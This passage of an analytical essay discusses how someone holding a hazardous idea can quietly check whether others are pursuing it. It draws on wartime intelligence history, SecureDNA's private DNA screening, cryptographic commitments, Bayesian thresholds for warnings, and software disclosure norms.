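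His best source was a German physics journal that listed the physics lectures at every German university each semester. He thought these lists were almost impossible to fake, because people at a university would notice if a listed lecturer wasn't there. They showed nearly all the German physicists in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects. A similar list for Britain or the United States would have looked very different, because physicists had left for atomic work and other war projects.

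Heisenberg was an exception, since he was not listed as lecturing. A student in Leipzig had published a paper, apparently based on a thesis, that thanked another physicist, although the subject would have interested Heisenberg. Peierls concluded that Heisenberg was "up to something". He then looked in a journal of abstracts to see who was summarising papers on nuclear physics and isotope separation, and from this he listed people who were probably involved, including the physicist Karl Wirtz. His overall impression was that Germany had "some mild work going on, but no crash program".

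Later evidence supports both parts of this conclusion. *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (Heisenberg and Cassidy, 1995) reproduces a talk that Heisenberg gave to senior German research officials in February 1942. The talk shows that he understood the basics of how to obtain material for a bomb. Wirtz was working with him on reactors and isotope separation. But the German army had decided in January 1942 that fission would not contribute much to the war, and the work stayed small. Alsos, the Allied mission that followed the armies into Europe to investigate German science, later confirmed this. Peierls was speaking long after the war, when he knew the outcome, and he may have remembered his conclusion as firmer than it was.

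His method worked because he had seen what a large project did to Britain's universities and could look for the same disruption in Germany. The lists would not have revealed a small group who went on teaching while they secretly worked on a bomb. They could only show that Germany had no project on the scale of Britain's and America's, which was reassuring as long as a bomb needed a project that large.

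Historians also credit Klaus Fuchs with helping to read the German literature, though Peierls speaks only of himself in the recording. Peierls had recruited Fuchs, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Fuchs was a Soviet spy, and he was reporting on the Western project to Moscow while Flyorov was guessing at it from what the journals left out.

The findings did not slow the Allied project. Peierls joined the American work after Britain and the United States agreed in August 1943 to combine their efforts, and he later went to Los Alamos.

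### How signs mislead

Holders can easily confuse a lack of evidence with evidence that nothing is happening. Grabo reserves the term "negative indication" for a step that the analyst expected to see before an attack and can be reasonably sure has not occurred. If nobody was in a position to see the step, the accurate entry is "no information". A holder who searches English-language journals and finds nothing has learned something about groups that publish in English, but very little about a company that never publishes.

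A record of correct reassurances can hide this problem. Grabo estimated that things are fairly normal about 95% of the time, so an analyst who reports every week that all is well will usually be right, even with no current information. The same goes for a holder whose monthly checks keep finding nothing. If the chance of a second discovery is 1% a month, someone who never checks but keeps saying "nobody has found it yet" has about an 89% chance of being right throughout the first year.

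Watchers can also make mistakes in choosing whom to watch. Peierls started with physicists he knew and admitted that he didn't find everyone involved. His approach suited the 1940s, when few people could have worked on a bomb, and it would suit a field with a handful of capable laboratories today. It is much less effective where many people can do the work. Most lists of groups to watch would have left out the two master's students who rebuilt GPT-2, as well as most of the thousands of people who now report software flaws. In such fields it makes more sense to watch for the idea itself than to follow particular people.

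Good access to one group can also create false confidence. Before East Germany closed the border through Berlin in August 1961, Western intelligence thought it had better sources there than anywhere else in the communist world, and analysts trusted that somebody would leak the plan. Nobody did, and the closure came as a surprise even though Western patrols were passing close to the preparations.

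Some groups mislead others about what they are doing. An army's usual cover story is that its troops are on exercises, and the Soviet Union announced several exercises in the summer of 1968 while it was preparing to invade Czechoslovakia. Grabo cites a study by Barton Whaley, who found that military deception almost always worked, even with old tricks and against people skilled in deception. She adds that states seldom use it in peacetime, because a country soon loses credibility if it lies often. Most research groups have even less reason to lie, because they can simply say nothing. If the holder suspects deception, the signs that are hardest to fake deserve the most weight. It is harder for a group to pretend that a well-known professor is still teaching than to give a grant a vague title.

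Holders can also easily misjudge what other people want. In 1973 Israeli analysts thought Egypt was unlikely to attack because it could not defeat Israel. They were largely right about the military balance, but as Grabo explains, President Sadat expected an attack to bring the political result he wanted even if his army lost. Similarly, a holder who assumes that nobody will publish an attack on a cipher until it works in practice may see the paper appear years earlier than expected, because a cryptographer can build a reputation on an attack that is far too slow to use.

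The last problem is that the person reading the signs may refuse to believe them, which Grabo thought was the most common way analysts failed. In the mid-1950s, an intelligent and experienced supervisor resisted for weeks the conclusion that the Soviet Union was about to sell arms to the Middle East, despite almost overwhelming evidence. The Soviet Union had never exported arms outside the communist world, so he concluded that it never would. A holder convinced that the idea is too strange for anyone else to think of could make the same mistake.

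The opposite mistake, seeing a threat with little evidence for it, tends to follow a fright. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, many of the officials who had been most surprised became the most worried that Romania would be next. Their concern lasted a long time, although Grabo found almost no evidence of Soviet troops gathering on the Romanian border. People who hold a hazardous idea are prone to this mistake because they know what the idea could do, and they can interpret a rival's new, closed or unchanged laboratory as support for the same fear.

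The holder can get some protection against false alarms by writing down, before looking, both the innocent explanations and what they would expect to see if nobody were working on the idea. Someone who expects a normal group to hire two people a year can't then treat the second hire as a warning sign. The holder can also ask a colleague who knows the field, but not the idea, whether a group's hiring or silence is unusual.

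## Watching without giving the idea away

Looking for others who are pursuing an idea can spread it. If a cryptographer asks three colleagues whether anyone has extended a certain attack, all three learn that she thinks it might be possible, and one of them may try it.

Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, which arises when merely drawing attention to a potent idea increases the risk, even if the idea is already "known". He explains that there are countless ways to do harm, so anything that marks out a few as promising shortens an attacker's search. Suppose 200 approaches look equally plausible and only one works. An attacker who tries them in random order will need about 100 attempts on average. A hint that narrows the field to ten, including the one that works, cuts the average to between five and six, even if the hint contains nothing about how that approach works.

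Being in print therefore does not always make an idea safe to discuss. Suppression can also draw attention, as it did when Flyorov noticed the missing papers on fission. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### How monitoring leaks

How much a question reveals depends on who asks it and how often people ask it for ordinary reasons. Suppose a colleague gives a neglected approach a 1% chance of working. A specialist then asks him about it, and he thinks she is 20 times more likely to ask if she knows that it works than if she doesn't. The odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, so he should now give it about a 17% chance. The same question from a student would raise his estimate much less, because students ask about all sorts of things. Vague wording may not hide what the specialist knows if she has never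 shown any interest in the subject before.

The company that receives a search query probably doesn't care about it, but may keep it for years. If the query combines two terms that nobody has put together before, it may contain the whole idea. A standing alert keeps the holder's sensitive terms in one place, next to her name, so a single theft can expose them all. Asking a laboratory for a sample or an unpublished method is even riskier, because the laboratory will usually want to know why, and it may be the other party.

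The holder can also give herself away if she starts going to different conference sessions or downloading another group's code, since these are the kind of signs she is looking for in others. Peierls avoided this problem when he studied German lecture lists, because nobody in Germany could tell who was reading a printed journal in Britain.

An organisation's visible interest in an idea reveals most when others watch that organisation closely. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) tells the AI company's staff what to keep from outsiders, and covers only information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence, such as new code for training networks faster. Staff must also hide the fact that Conjecture has used a published technique for this purpose, or is merely interested in using one, because the news would draw attention to the technique.

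A company can have reason to hide its interest in a technique even after the technique is published. Researchers publish far more techniques than anyone can try, so rivals can learn which ones are worth their time by watching what a capable company chooses. The policy includes no evidence of how often rivals do this, and the rule would achieve little for someone whose choices nobody watches.

Conjecture also asks its staff for "meta-honesty". If someone asks them directly, they should say they follow a policy of hiding some things and explain why. This protects a secret only if they answer every question about their work the same way. An employee who says "no, we aren't doing that" about nine topics but mentions the policy when asked about a tenth reveals that the company is hiding work on the tenth.

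### Prompts to AI services

A holder who asks an AI service whether anyone has published an idea has to describe the idea to the company that runs the service. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley raised a related worry in the message that began the mailing list discussion on software flaws described earlier. He wrote that AI companies feed prompts and results back into their training data, "presumably" making it easier for later users to find the same information. He wondered how long this would take and whether shorter embargoes would help. He also suggested nobody should use a language model to write a fix or an advisory for a flaw under embargo.

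Dahlman (2026) replied the same day that most providers do collect data from non-business users by default. But he pointed out that embargoes on these lists last at most 14 days, much less than it takes to train a large model. He thought even a 90-day embargo was probably too short for this to be a primary concern. AI coding tools seemed riskier to him, because some can read files on a user's computer without asking.

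Stanley's worry is plausible, but none of these messages includes a measured effect. The duplicate reports maintainers receive aren't good evidence for it either, because the shared tools Bachmeyer (2026) blamed could explain them without any leak. Tarreau (2026) thought even a small model would be enough for a determined researcher who ran it several times. Someone could test for leakage by putting invented facts into prompts and checking whether later models repeat them.

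Dahlman's reassurance also depends on the secret being short-lived. A holder who intends to stay silent for five years should expect companies to train several new models in that time. She could run a model on her own computer instead, but it would probably have less information about the recent work she wants to ask about.

### Matching in secret

People can sometimes check for a hazard without showing anyone what it is. Companies that make DNA to order want to refuse orders for dangerous sequences. But an order may be a customer's trade secret, and a full list of hazards could help an attacker. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system that compares orders with a hazard list while keeping both private.

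The DNA company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, and SecureDNA compares hashes of these pieces with hashes of the listed hazards. A hash is a scrambled value that is hard to reverse, but the pieces are so short that someone could hash every possible one and look up any value in the results. SecureDNA prevents this by adding a secret key. If they had the key, the DNA company could work out the list by guessing, and the database's operator could work out the orders. Separate computers, called key servers, therefore hold the key and apply it without receiving the DNA sequence.

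Write M(*x*) for the hash of a piece *x*, and *k* for the key. The check then has four steps:

1. The company picks a random number β and sends M(*x*)^β to the key servers.
2. The key servers raise this to the power *k* and return M(*x*)^(β*k*).
3. The company cancels β, which leaves M(*x*)^*k*.
4. The company sends this value to the database, which already holds M(*d*)^*k* for every listed piece *d*. The values match if the pieces are the same.

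Small numbers show how β cancels. Suppose we keep only remainders after division by 23, and let M(*x*) be 2, β be 3 and *k* be 7. The company sends 2^3, which is 8. The key servers return 8^7, which leaves 12. The powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, and 3 × 4 is one more than 11, so raising to the fourth power undoes the cubing. The company calculates 12^4, which leaves 13, the same remainder as 2^7, or M(*x*)^*k*. The key servers received only the 8, which a different piece could have produced with a different β. The real system uses numbers so large that nobody is expected to be able to work out *k* from the results.

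Anyone who stole *k* could test guesses about both the orders and the list, so the designers divided the key. In their example, five servers each hold a share and any three can do the calculation, but two shares reveal nothing about the key. The technique comes from Adi Shamir. The key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each share is a point on the parabola. Three points determine the parabola, but with only two the crossing could be at any height. Each server applies its own share and the company combines the answers, so nobody has to reassemble the key. The designers also planned to replace the shares regularly, so a thief would have to break into three servers before the next change. The servers limit how many pieces anyone can check in a day, so discovering the list by guessing is impractical.

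### Hidden entries and what a match reveals

The same method could add a hazard to the list without disclosing it. The person adding it would put its pieces through the key servers and send only the resulting values to the database. The database's operator could compare these values with later orders but could not read them. Baum and colleagues hoped eventually to accept threats that are not yet publicly known, which only the researcher and one approved curator would be able to identify. They wanted more security testing first, and every entry in the database they described was already public. A hidden entry would also be harder to correct, because only two people could notice a mistake in it.

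When part of an order matches an entry on the list, the company is told, and the reply identifies the hazard if it is public. The database's operator can see which coded entry matched and whose certificate came with the query, but cannot read the rest of the order. A match doesn't reveal what the customer intends, and many customers have good reasons for their orders. Laboratories with permission to work on a hazard can attach a certificate that lets the order through.

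If no public hazard explains a refusal, the customer may conclude that somebody considers the sequence dangerous, so a hidden entry could create an attention hazard the first time it matched. The designers built the system to block orders, so a holder who wanted to hear about matches would need a separate arrangement with the operators.

### Speed, errors and gaps

Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on more than 150,000 sequences that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made, containing about 67 million base pairs (the units of DNA's code). The system would have refused 0.41% of the sequences, and the researchers found no random false alarms. If the sequences were independent, this would put their true rate below about 1 in 50,000 with 95% confidence, but many were repeat orders, so the evidence is weaker. The result also depends on what counts as a false alarm. Nearly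 two fifths of the refusals were for relatives of listed viruses, which the researchers counted as correct because almost all of these relatives can cause disease too.

The prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run and could screen 10 billion base pairs in that time. It checked a typical order faster than most web pages load. The researchers estimated that $50,000 of hardware would let it screen all the DNA companies make worldwide for the next five years.

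The false-alarm rate does not show how many hazards the system misses. In August 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, began monthly tests of DNA companies' screening, using 1,000 sequences, of which companies should flag 200. A company that flagged all 200 could still miss up to about 1.5% of such sequences, at 95% confidence.

Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found a weakness that could be exploited without breaking the cryptography. The key servers and database could not confirm which company was contacting them, so an attacker who controlled one server could pose as honest companies, get around the query limits and probably learn some of the hazard list. Sherman and colleagues rated the risk as low, partly because the operators monitor for unusual activity. Version 1.1.0 fixed the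 fault. SecureDNA's team told them that keeping the list secret was not very important, since most known hazards are already public. A holder adding an unpublished hazard would need much stronger protection.

*Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the US policy group ARI, reports that the United States has no universal screening requirement and that experts estimate 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. Screening would miss a larger share of orders from people with something to hide, because they will look for a company that doesn't screen. People with their own synthesis machines may also be able to avoid it. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* argues that covering roughly 80% of commercial providers could still reduce the risk, as long as outsiders can't tell which ones screen. Baum and colleagues expect AI-designed proteins to make screening less effective over time.

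Private matching works only if the holder can describe the hazard as an exact pattern in advance. This is possible for a DNA sequence, but a cryptographer's idea can appear in many wordings and notations. And SecureDNA checks only orders for material, so it would miss a group that is still planning its work or writing a paper.

### Simpler precautions

Most holders will need a cruder method, such as watching a broad category and sorting the results in private. A cryptographer worried about one cipher can download every new abstract on ciphers and search the files on her own computer, so nobody else sees her search terms. This loses some accuracy, because she can search only what she can download, and an abstract may not mention the part that matters. Reading the papers instead would take her 100 hours a year if there were 600 of them and each took ten minutes, and she would miss more if she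 skimmed. Asking colleagues broad questions has a similar drawback, because someone asked about new work on ciphers may describe five projects and forget a sixth.

The holder can also ask through a trusted intermediary. An editor or the author of a survey already has a reason to ask what people are working on, so the question reveals less. If the intermediary knows the idea, he can recognise it in an answer, but he is also one more person who could leak it. If he doesn't know it, he may leave out a detail that would have mattered to her. If two groups trust the same intermediary, he can tell them that their secrets overlap without either group describing its idea to the other.

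### Keeping a claim to credit

A holder who stays silent risks losing credit if someone else publishes first. She can reduce this risk with a dated cryptographic commitment. She writes down the idea, adds a long random string, hashes the whole text and publishes only the hash. If someone else later publishes the idea, she can reveal her text and the string, and anyone can check that they produce the same hash. The random string prevents others from testing guesses about a short or predictable text. Scientists used a cruder version centuries ago. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 and revealed the solution two years later.

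Anthropic (2026) publishes hashes as commitments to software flaws that its Claude models find. Each hash is made from the details of one finding, and the public ledger listed 7,349 of them on 2 November 2026. Until Anthropic has notified the software's maintainers, outsiders can see only the hash and a date. The date comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. A holder who expects a dispute over who was first should post her hash where other people will date and archive it, such as on a public mailing list.

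A commitment proves that somebody had a text by a certain date, but the text could still be wrong. Someone could also commit to ten contradictory guesses and later reveal only the correct one. Anthropic's ledger makes this easier to notice, because withdrawn entries stay on it and are marked as withdrawn. Making a commitment can attract attention, though it doesn't make the holder's monitoring less accurate. If a well-known cryptographer publishes a single hash, people can tell she has a secret, but they learn very little from one more line in a ledger of thousands.

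In March 2026 Google researchers used a more informative method. They had designed a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects many cryptocurrencies. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that they withheld the design and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without seeing the details behind it. About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) that it had exploited bugs in Google's code to produce a proof of an even better design that it didn't have. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

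By publishing its proof, Google also revealed that a better design existed. Craig Gidney, one of the researchers, wrote that the team had not expected the proofs to survive the year. According to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), others had reproduced the hidden design and improved on it within two months. They might have done so without the announcement, but a holder who wants to hide what is possible would be safer publishing only a hash.

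## From signs to a probability and a decision

Quiet watching usually yields a few weak signs that point in different directions. For example, a group may stop publishing, while a search of its grants and job adverts finds nothing unusual. The holder has to combine these signs into a probability that the group is pursuing the hazard, then decide whether that probability is high enough to justify acting.

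The arithmetic for both steps is short. The worked example uses invented numbers because nobody seems to have measured the real ones for this kind of hazard.

### Combining the signs

Suppose the holder thinks there is a 10% chance that a group is pursuing the hazard, and then the group stops publishing. To update her estimate, she needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the silence is if the group is pursuing the hazard as if it isn't. If half of the groups pursuing it would fall silent, compared with a tenth of other groups, the ratio is 5.

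The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 5 gives odds of 5 to 9, which is a probability of 5/14, or about 36%. Counting groups gives the same result. Among 100 groups like this one, ten would be pursuing the hazard, and five of those would fall silent. Nine of the other 90 would also fall silent, so five of the 14 silent groups would be pursuing the hazard.

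The holder next runs a search that would catch 60% of such projects and finds nothing. A group with a project had a 40% chance of passing the search, while a group without one was certain to pass if the search never raises a false alarm. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.4, which lowers the odds from 5:9 to 2:9. The probability falls to 2/11, or about 18%, but she should still be more worried than when she started.

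Mistakes in the inputs can distort the result more than mistakes in the arithmetic. The starting 10% has to be the chance that this particular group is pursuing the idea, whereas rediscovery rates in software give the chance that anyone finds a flaw. If there is a 10% chance that one of 30 equally likely groups is pursuing the idea, each group starts at about a third of 1%. If one group then falls silent, its probability rises to less than 2%.

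The holder should also check how often innocent groups fall silent. She could count how many of 50 comparable groups published nothing in an ordinary year. If a quarter of them did, rather than the tenth she had assumed, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and the silence would raise her estimate from 10% to only 18%.

She can multiply the ratios for two signs only if the signs don't share a cause other than the project itself. Suppose the group also stops giving talks, which is also five times as likely if it is pursuing the hazard as if it isn't. Multiplying by both ratios gives odds of 25 to 9, or 74%. But a group that stops publishing for any reason will probably stop giving talks as well. In that case the second sign adds very little, and the probability stays close to 36%.

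### What an empty search is worth

If the probability before a search is *p*, and the search would catch a share *d* of such projects, the probability after it finds nothing is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

An empty search is reassuring only to the extent that it would have found a project if there were one. In the example, an empty search lowers the holder's probability from 36% to 28% if it would catch 30% of projects, and to 5% if it would catch 90%. If it could not have caught any, her probability stays at 36%.

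Search planners use the same rule to find wrecks. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard, and searches over the next two years failed to find the wreck. French investigators then asked a team of analysts to estimate where it lay. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes their method. The team represented the possible locations by 75,000 weighted points. For each failed search, they multiplied the weight of every point by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, and then rescaled the weights to add up to one. This shifted weight away from well-searched areas. Searchers used the resulting map in 2011 and found the wreck after about a week.

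One of the earlier searches had listened for the beacons on the plane's flight recorders. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), a published comment on the paper, points out that this search seems to have covered the crash site without finding anything. If the analysts had treated the area as cleared, ships following their map would have searched somewhere else. The case shows that treating an earlier search as perfect can lead later ones away from the target. It doesn't prove that the method is reliable, since it is a single success and the wreck lay near the plane's last known position, a natural place to look.

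The holder's 60% could be wrong in a similar way. The group in the example has stopped publishing, so a search that relies on publications is less likely than usual to catch it. Suppose the search catches 60% of projects in general but only 20% of those run by silent groups. Finding nothing then lowers the odds from 5:9 to 4:9, which leaves a probability of 31% rather than 18%.

Stone and colleagues note that planners often have to guess how well their sensors will work, because nobody has tested them on the object they are looking for. A holder can do slightly better by trying the search on projects that were once secret and later came to light. If it would have caught six out of ten using only the records available while they were secret, 60% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that it would catch a current one. That is probably still too high, because the best-hidden projects never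 came to light, so the test leaves them out.

If two different searches each catch 60% of projects and miss them for unrelated reasons, finding nothing in either would lower the holder's estimate that a group has a project from 36% to 8%. Running the same search twice on the same journals would leave her at 18%, because it would miss the same projects both times. Her estimate should also rise as the results age. If a group without a project has a 1% chance of starting one each month, her 18% will rise to about 27% within a year.

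### A threshold for a private warning

Now suppose the holder is considering a private letter to the group. If the group is pursuing the hazard, the letter averts a loss of 50 on average, after allowing for the chance that the group ignores it. If the group is innocent, the letter costs 5, because it teaches the idea to people who didn't have it. She should send the letter when the expected gain is larger than the expected cost:

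50*p* > 5(1 − *p*).

This holds when *p* is above 5/55, or about 9%. More generally, if a warning prevents harm *B* when it goes to a pursuing group and causes harm *C* when it goes to an innocent one, the threshold is *C*/(*B* + *C*). After the silence and the empty search, the holder's probability is 18%, twice the threshold, so she should write.

The answer changes if a mistaken letter would do more harm. Suppose that the group is careless with secrets, and teaching it the idea would do 20 units of harm. The threshold is then 20/70, or about 29%. When the group fell silent, the holder's probability was 36%, and a letter would have done 5 units of net good on average. After the empty search, her probability is 18%, and a letter would do about 7 units of net harm on average. The search has reversed the decision, which it would not have done with the smaller harm assumed earlier.

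That reversal may be wrong. If the search catches only 20% of silent groups, the probability is 31%, just above the threshold, and the letter is worth sending. With inputs this rough, a margin of two percentage points is too small to base a decision on. The holder would do better to find out more about how well her search works, or to reduce what the letter gives away. Vaguer wording helps only if it reduces the harm from a mistake by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit, so halving both would leave the threshold at 29%.

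### A threshold for each response

A private letter reveals the idea to one group, while a public warning may reveal it to everybody. A report to the authorities can stop people who would ignore a letter, but it can also get an innocent group investigated. The responses therefore have different values of *B* and *C*, so no single probability threshold works for all of them. The figures in this table are again invented.

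| Response | Loss averted if the group is pursuing the hazard | Cost if it is not | Better than nothing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a trusted intermediary | 5 | 0.25 | 5% |
| Private warning | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| Report to the authorities | 60 | 30 | 33% |
| Public warning | 70 | 140 | 67% |

Passing a threshold only means that a response is better than doing nothing. A probability of 36% is above the thresholds for both a private warning and a report to the authorities, but the private warning gains about 15 units on average and the report only about 2. On these figures, the report becomes the better choice only when the probability reaches 71%.

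Defences need a different calculation, because the holder pays for them whether or not anyone is pursuing the hazard. If a defence costs 3 units and would avert 30 units of harm, it is worth building when the chance that anybody releases the idea is above 10%. That chance will be higher than the chance for any one group.

The formula also explains why it usually makes sense to start with steps that the holder can undo. If a mistake is easy to reverse, *C* is small, so the threshold is low and the holder reaches it early. She can draft a letter and find out who would receive it without sending it, but once someone has read it, she can't make them forget the idea. Some steps only look reversible. If she asks a colleague a casual question to gather information, he may remember it for years.

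### When to wait for more signs

Another search is worth waiting for only if its result could change what the holder does. If the harm from a mistake is set at 5, she should write to the silent group whatever the search finds, because even if it finds nothing, her probability of a project would still be 18%, above the 9% threshold. Waiting for the search would use up lead time without improving her decision about the letter.

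If a mistake does 20 units of harm, searching first is useful. Writing at once, when the chance of a project is 36%, gains 5 units on average. If she searches first, she has a 21% chance (60% of 36%) of finding a project. She then writes only if she finds one, which averts 50 units of harm. This plan gains about 10.7 units on average, more than twice as much as writing at once.

But the warning may do less good after a delay. Searching first is still the better plan if the delay removes less than about 53% of the letter's benefit, because 47% of 10.7 is about 5. If each month of waiting removed a tenth of the original benefit, the holder could search for five months before sending the letter and still come out ahead, but not for six. If the group were about to submit a paper, even a week might be too long.

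This calculation assumes that the search uses no resources and doesn't give her away. It also assumes that she will learn something by waiting, which may be optimistic. In the CIA's *Strategic Warning*, Grabo explains that a country can almost never completely hide the movement of large forces, but has a good chance of hiding its final preparations for an attack. Even if someone detects these preparations, they may have very little time to respond. Similarly, a holder who has seen the early signs of a project could wait for a decisive sign and not see one until the paper appears.

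In his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's book about Pearl Harbor, the economist Thomas Schelling describes people who can't rise to the occasion until they are sure it is the occasion, by which time it is usually too late (quoted in SKMurphy, *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder to keep asking for one more sign. Some software disclosure policies go further and specify which events will trigger publication.

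### Why warnings fail to produce action

A correct warning may still achieve nothing, because the person who receives it has to believe it and act. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) argues that governments' major failures to anticipate attacks were due mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often dismissed correct estimates, and less to analysts overlooking the evidence. Betts's *Surprise Attack* makes the same case about mid-twentieth-century surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts.

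In all these cases, the attack came. Leaders have presumably also ignored many warnings of attacks that never happened, but those cases are rarely written about. The cases here therefore show that disbelief can be disastrous, but not that leaders are generally too skeptical of warnings. A leader who believed every warning would spend most of the time preparing for attacks that didn't happen.

Clearer evidence doesn't always help. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) cites three researchers who conclude that US intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Presidents and defence officials largely failed to recognise these warnings because they were pursuing other, sometimes contradictory, policies. A research group three years into a project is in much the same position when a stranger writes to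 say the project is dangerous. In an interview that the US Army War College published under the same title, Copple suggests treating unambiguous warning as "nice to have", because the confirmation people wait for usually comes as an attack.

False alarms make people even less likely to believe later warnings. In May 1973 the Israeli command thought an attack was more likely than it did in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. Betts reports in a note to his 1978 article that David Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff, complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers after being wrong in May. He couldn't persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right.

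A holder who follows the threshold correctly will still raise many false alarms. If she warns every group that reaches 18%, nine out of 11 warnings will go to innocent groups. This is worthwhile if each mistake does 5 units of harm, since the two useful warnings avert 100 units and the nine mistakes do 45. But the people who receive the warnings see only that she is usually wrong. If each wasted warning also takes a tenth off the value of a later one that would have averted 50 units, a mistake does 10 units of harm in total. The threshold then rises to 17%, and a warning at 18% is barely justified.

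A successful warning can look like a false alarm. Betts cites Avi Shlaim's observation that if analysts predict a war and the attacker calls it off because he has lost the advantage of surprise, the prediction appears to have been wrong. Similarly, a group that drops its project after receiving a letter may never admit that it had one. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) challenges the sorting of warnings into successes and failures, and such cases are one reason to avoid it.

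Counting correct predictions can be just as misleading. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who worked there from 1903 to 1950. Every year people came to him predicting war, he told them they were mistaken, and he was wrong only twice. But if major wars break out twice in 48 years, a precaution that costs 1 unit a year and averts 50 units of loss in each war is worth taking every year. It would cost 48 units over the period and avert 100, even though it would be wasted in 46 of those years.

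People who act on a warning also face personal consequences that the calculation leaves out. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* observes that a policymaker who acts on a warning that turns out to be wrong suffers visible consequences, and everyone knows who is to blame. A holder may feel the same pressure. Suppose that wrongly accusing a group would embarrass her as much as a loss of 20 units. She will then act as if a mistake meant a loss of 25, and won't write the letter until her probability reaches 33%, though 9% would be enough to justify it. She faces no such embarrassment for keeping quiet, because if the idea is secret, nobody will know that she could have warned them.

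Betts doubted that the usual remedies, including worst-case analysis and appointing a devil's advocate, would cure these problems. Treating every sign as if the worst were true amounts to setting the threshold at zero, and it would produce so many false alarms that people would stop listening. A holder can take more modest precautions, such as writing down the threshold and her reasons before the signs come in. She can also tell the recipient that the chance is about one in five, so that the recipient has less reason to feel misled if nothing happens.

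### "Others will publish it anyway"

A researcher with a dangerous result may use the same probability to argue for publishing, saying that somebody else is bound to publish it, so holding it back would achieve nothing. This is partly true. In the earlier example of an idea that would do 100 units of harm, silence averted only 10 when others were 90% likely to release it. Publishing would then be worthwhile if it did more than 10 units of good, perhaps by letting people repair their systems in time.

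But people who make this argument should have to show where the 90% comes from. Like any other estimate of what strangers are doing, it needs a starting rate and some signs. Ablon and Bogart found a median yearly rate of rediscovery for one stockpile of software exploits, and at that rate the chance of a second finder within three years is only about 16%. The date when others would publish matters too. If a released idea does 10 units of harm a year and others would publish it in three years, publishing it today adds 30 units of harm, even though publication was inevitable.

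A claim about what "others" will do can also be ambiguous, because "others" may mean attackers or other researchers. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a language model designed to generate fake news, so that researchers could study the threat. The team published the code and later released the largest version of the model as well. As Shevlane and Dafoe describe it, part of the justification was that malicious people would find it easy to build their own model. They count this claim about what attackers can do without help as relevant. But they tell researchers to disregard the claim that another research group will soon publish the same thing, and to ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

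They give no detailed argument for this, but an example shows why they might be right. Suppose ten groups have the same dangerous idea, and one publication is enough to do 100 units of harm. Each group thinks each of the other nine has a 30% chance of publishing. The chance that all nine stay silent is 0.7^9, or about 4%, so a group that keeps quiet averts only 4 units of harm on average. If publishing would bring it 5 units of credit, it publishes. If all ten groups reason this way, they gain at most 50 units between them and do 100 units of harm.

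Each group published even though it cared as much about the harm as about its own credit. If they had all expected the others to stay silent, each would have valued its own silence at 100 units, and none would have published to gain 5. Each published because it expected the others to, and so they proved one another right. If the groups instead ask what the whole field should do, they all stay silent, which is the better outcome.

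Sometimes the right decision is to disclose the hazard. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically, so a general policy of disclosing flaws after a short delay can make everybody safer. They contrast this with a method that a researcher published in 2003 for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The researcher acknowledged that there was no simple and fully effective countermeasure except to stop using master keys, and people would have had to change locks by hand in buildings all over the world.

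A lone holder doesn't set policy for the field. If the other nine groups will publish regardless of what she does, she loses 5 units by staying silent and protects nobody. She can use Shevlane and Dafoe's question to decide which norm to argue for, but not what to do while that norm doesn't exist. When groups decide separately, the least cautious one decides for all of them, which is part of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

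The strength of the objection depends on whether the others' decisions are connected to hers. If they admire her laboratory and tend to follow its example, she can't treat their choices as fixed. Suppose her silence would reduce each group's chance of publishing from 30% to 10%. The chance that all nine stay silent would rise from 4% to 39%, so her silence would avert about 39 units of harm, far more than the credit is worth. If the others have never heard of her, or have never considered that the idea might be dangerous, the objection is much stronger.

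Even then, the near certainty that others will publish is a better reason to prepare than to publish first, because publishing first would use up whatever time was left to build a defence.

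## What software security does when a second finder appears

People who find software flaws have to choose between preparing and publishing so often that they have written rules for making the choice. A finder can decide how long she will keep quiet, and what would make her speak sooner, before she knows whether anyone else has found the flaw. If she announces these terms in advance, the software's maker also knows how much time it has.

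### Deadlines set in advance

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to whoever can fix it and waits a fixed time, commonly 90 days, before publishing the details. If the flaw affects several companies' products, those involved also agree on an embargo, and none of them releases a fix or discusses the flaw publicly until it ends. The security writer jericho explains in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* that if one company releases its fix early, outsiders can study it and attack the products of companies still working on theirs.

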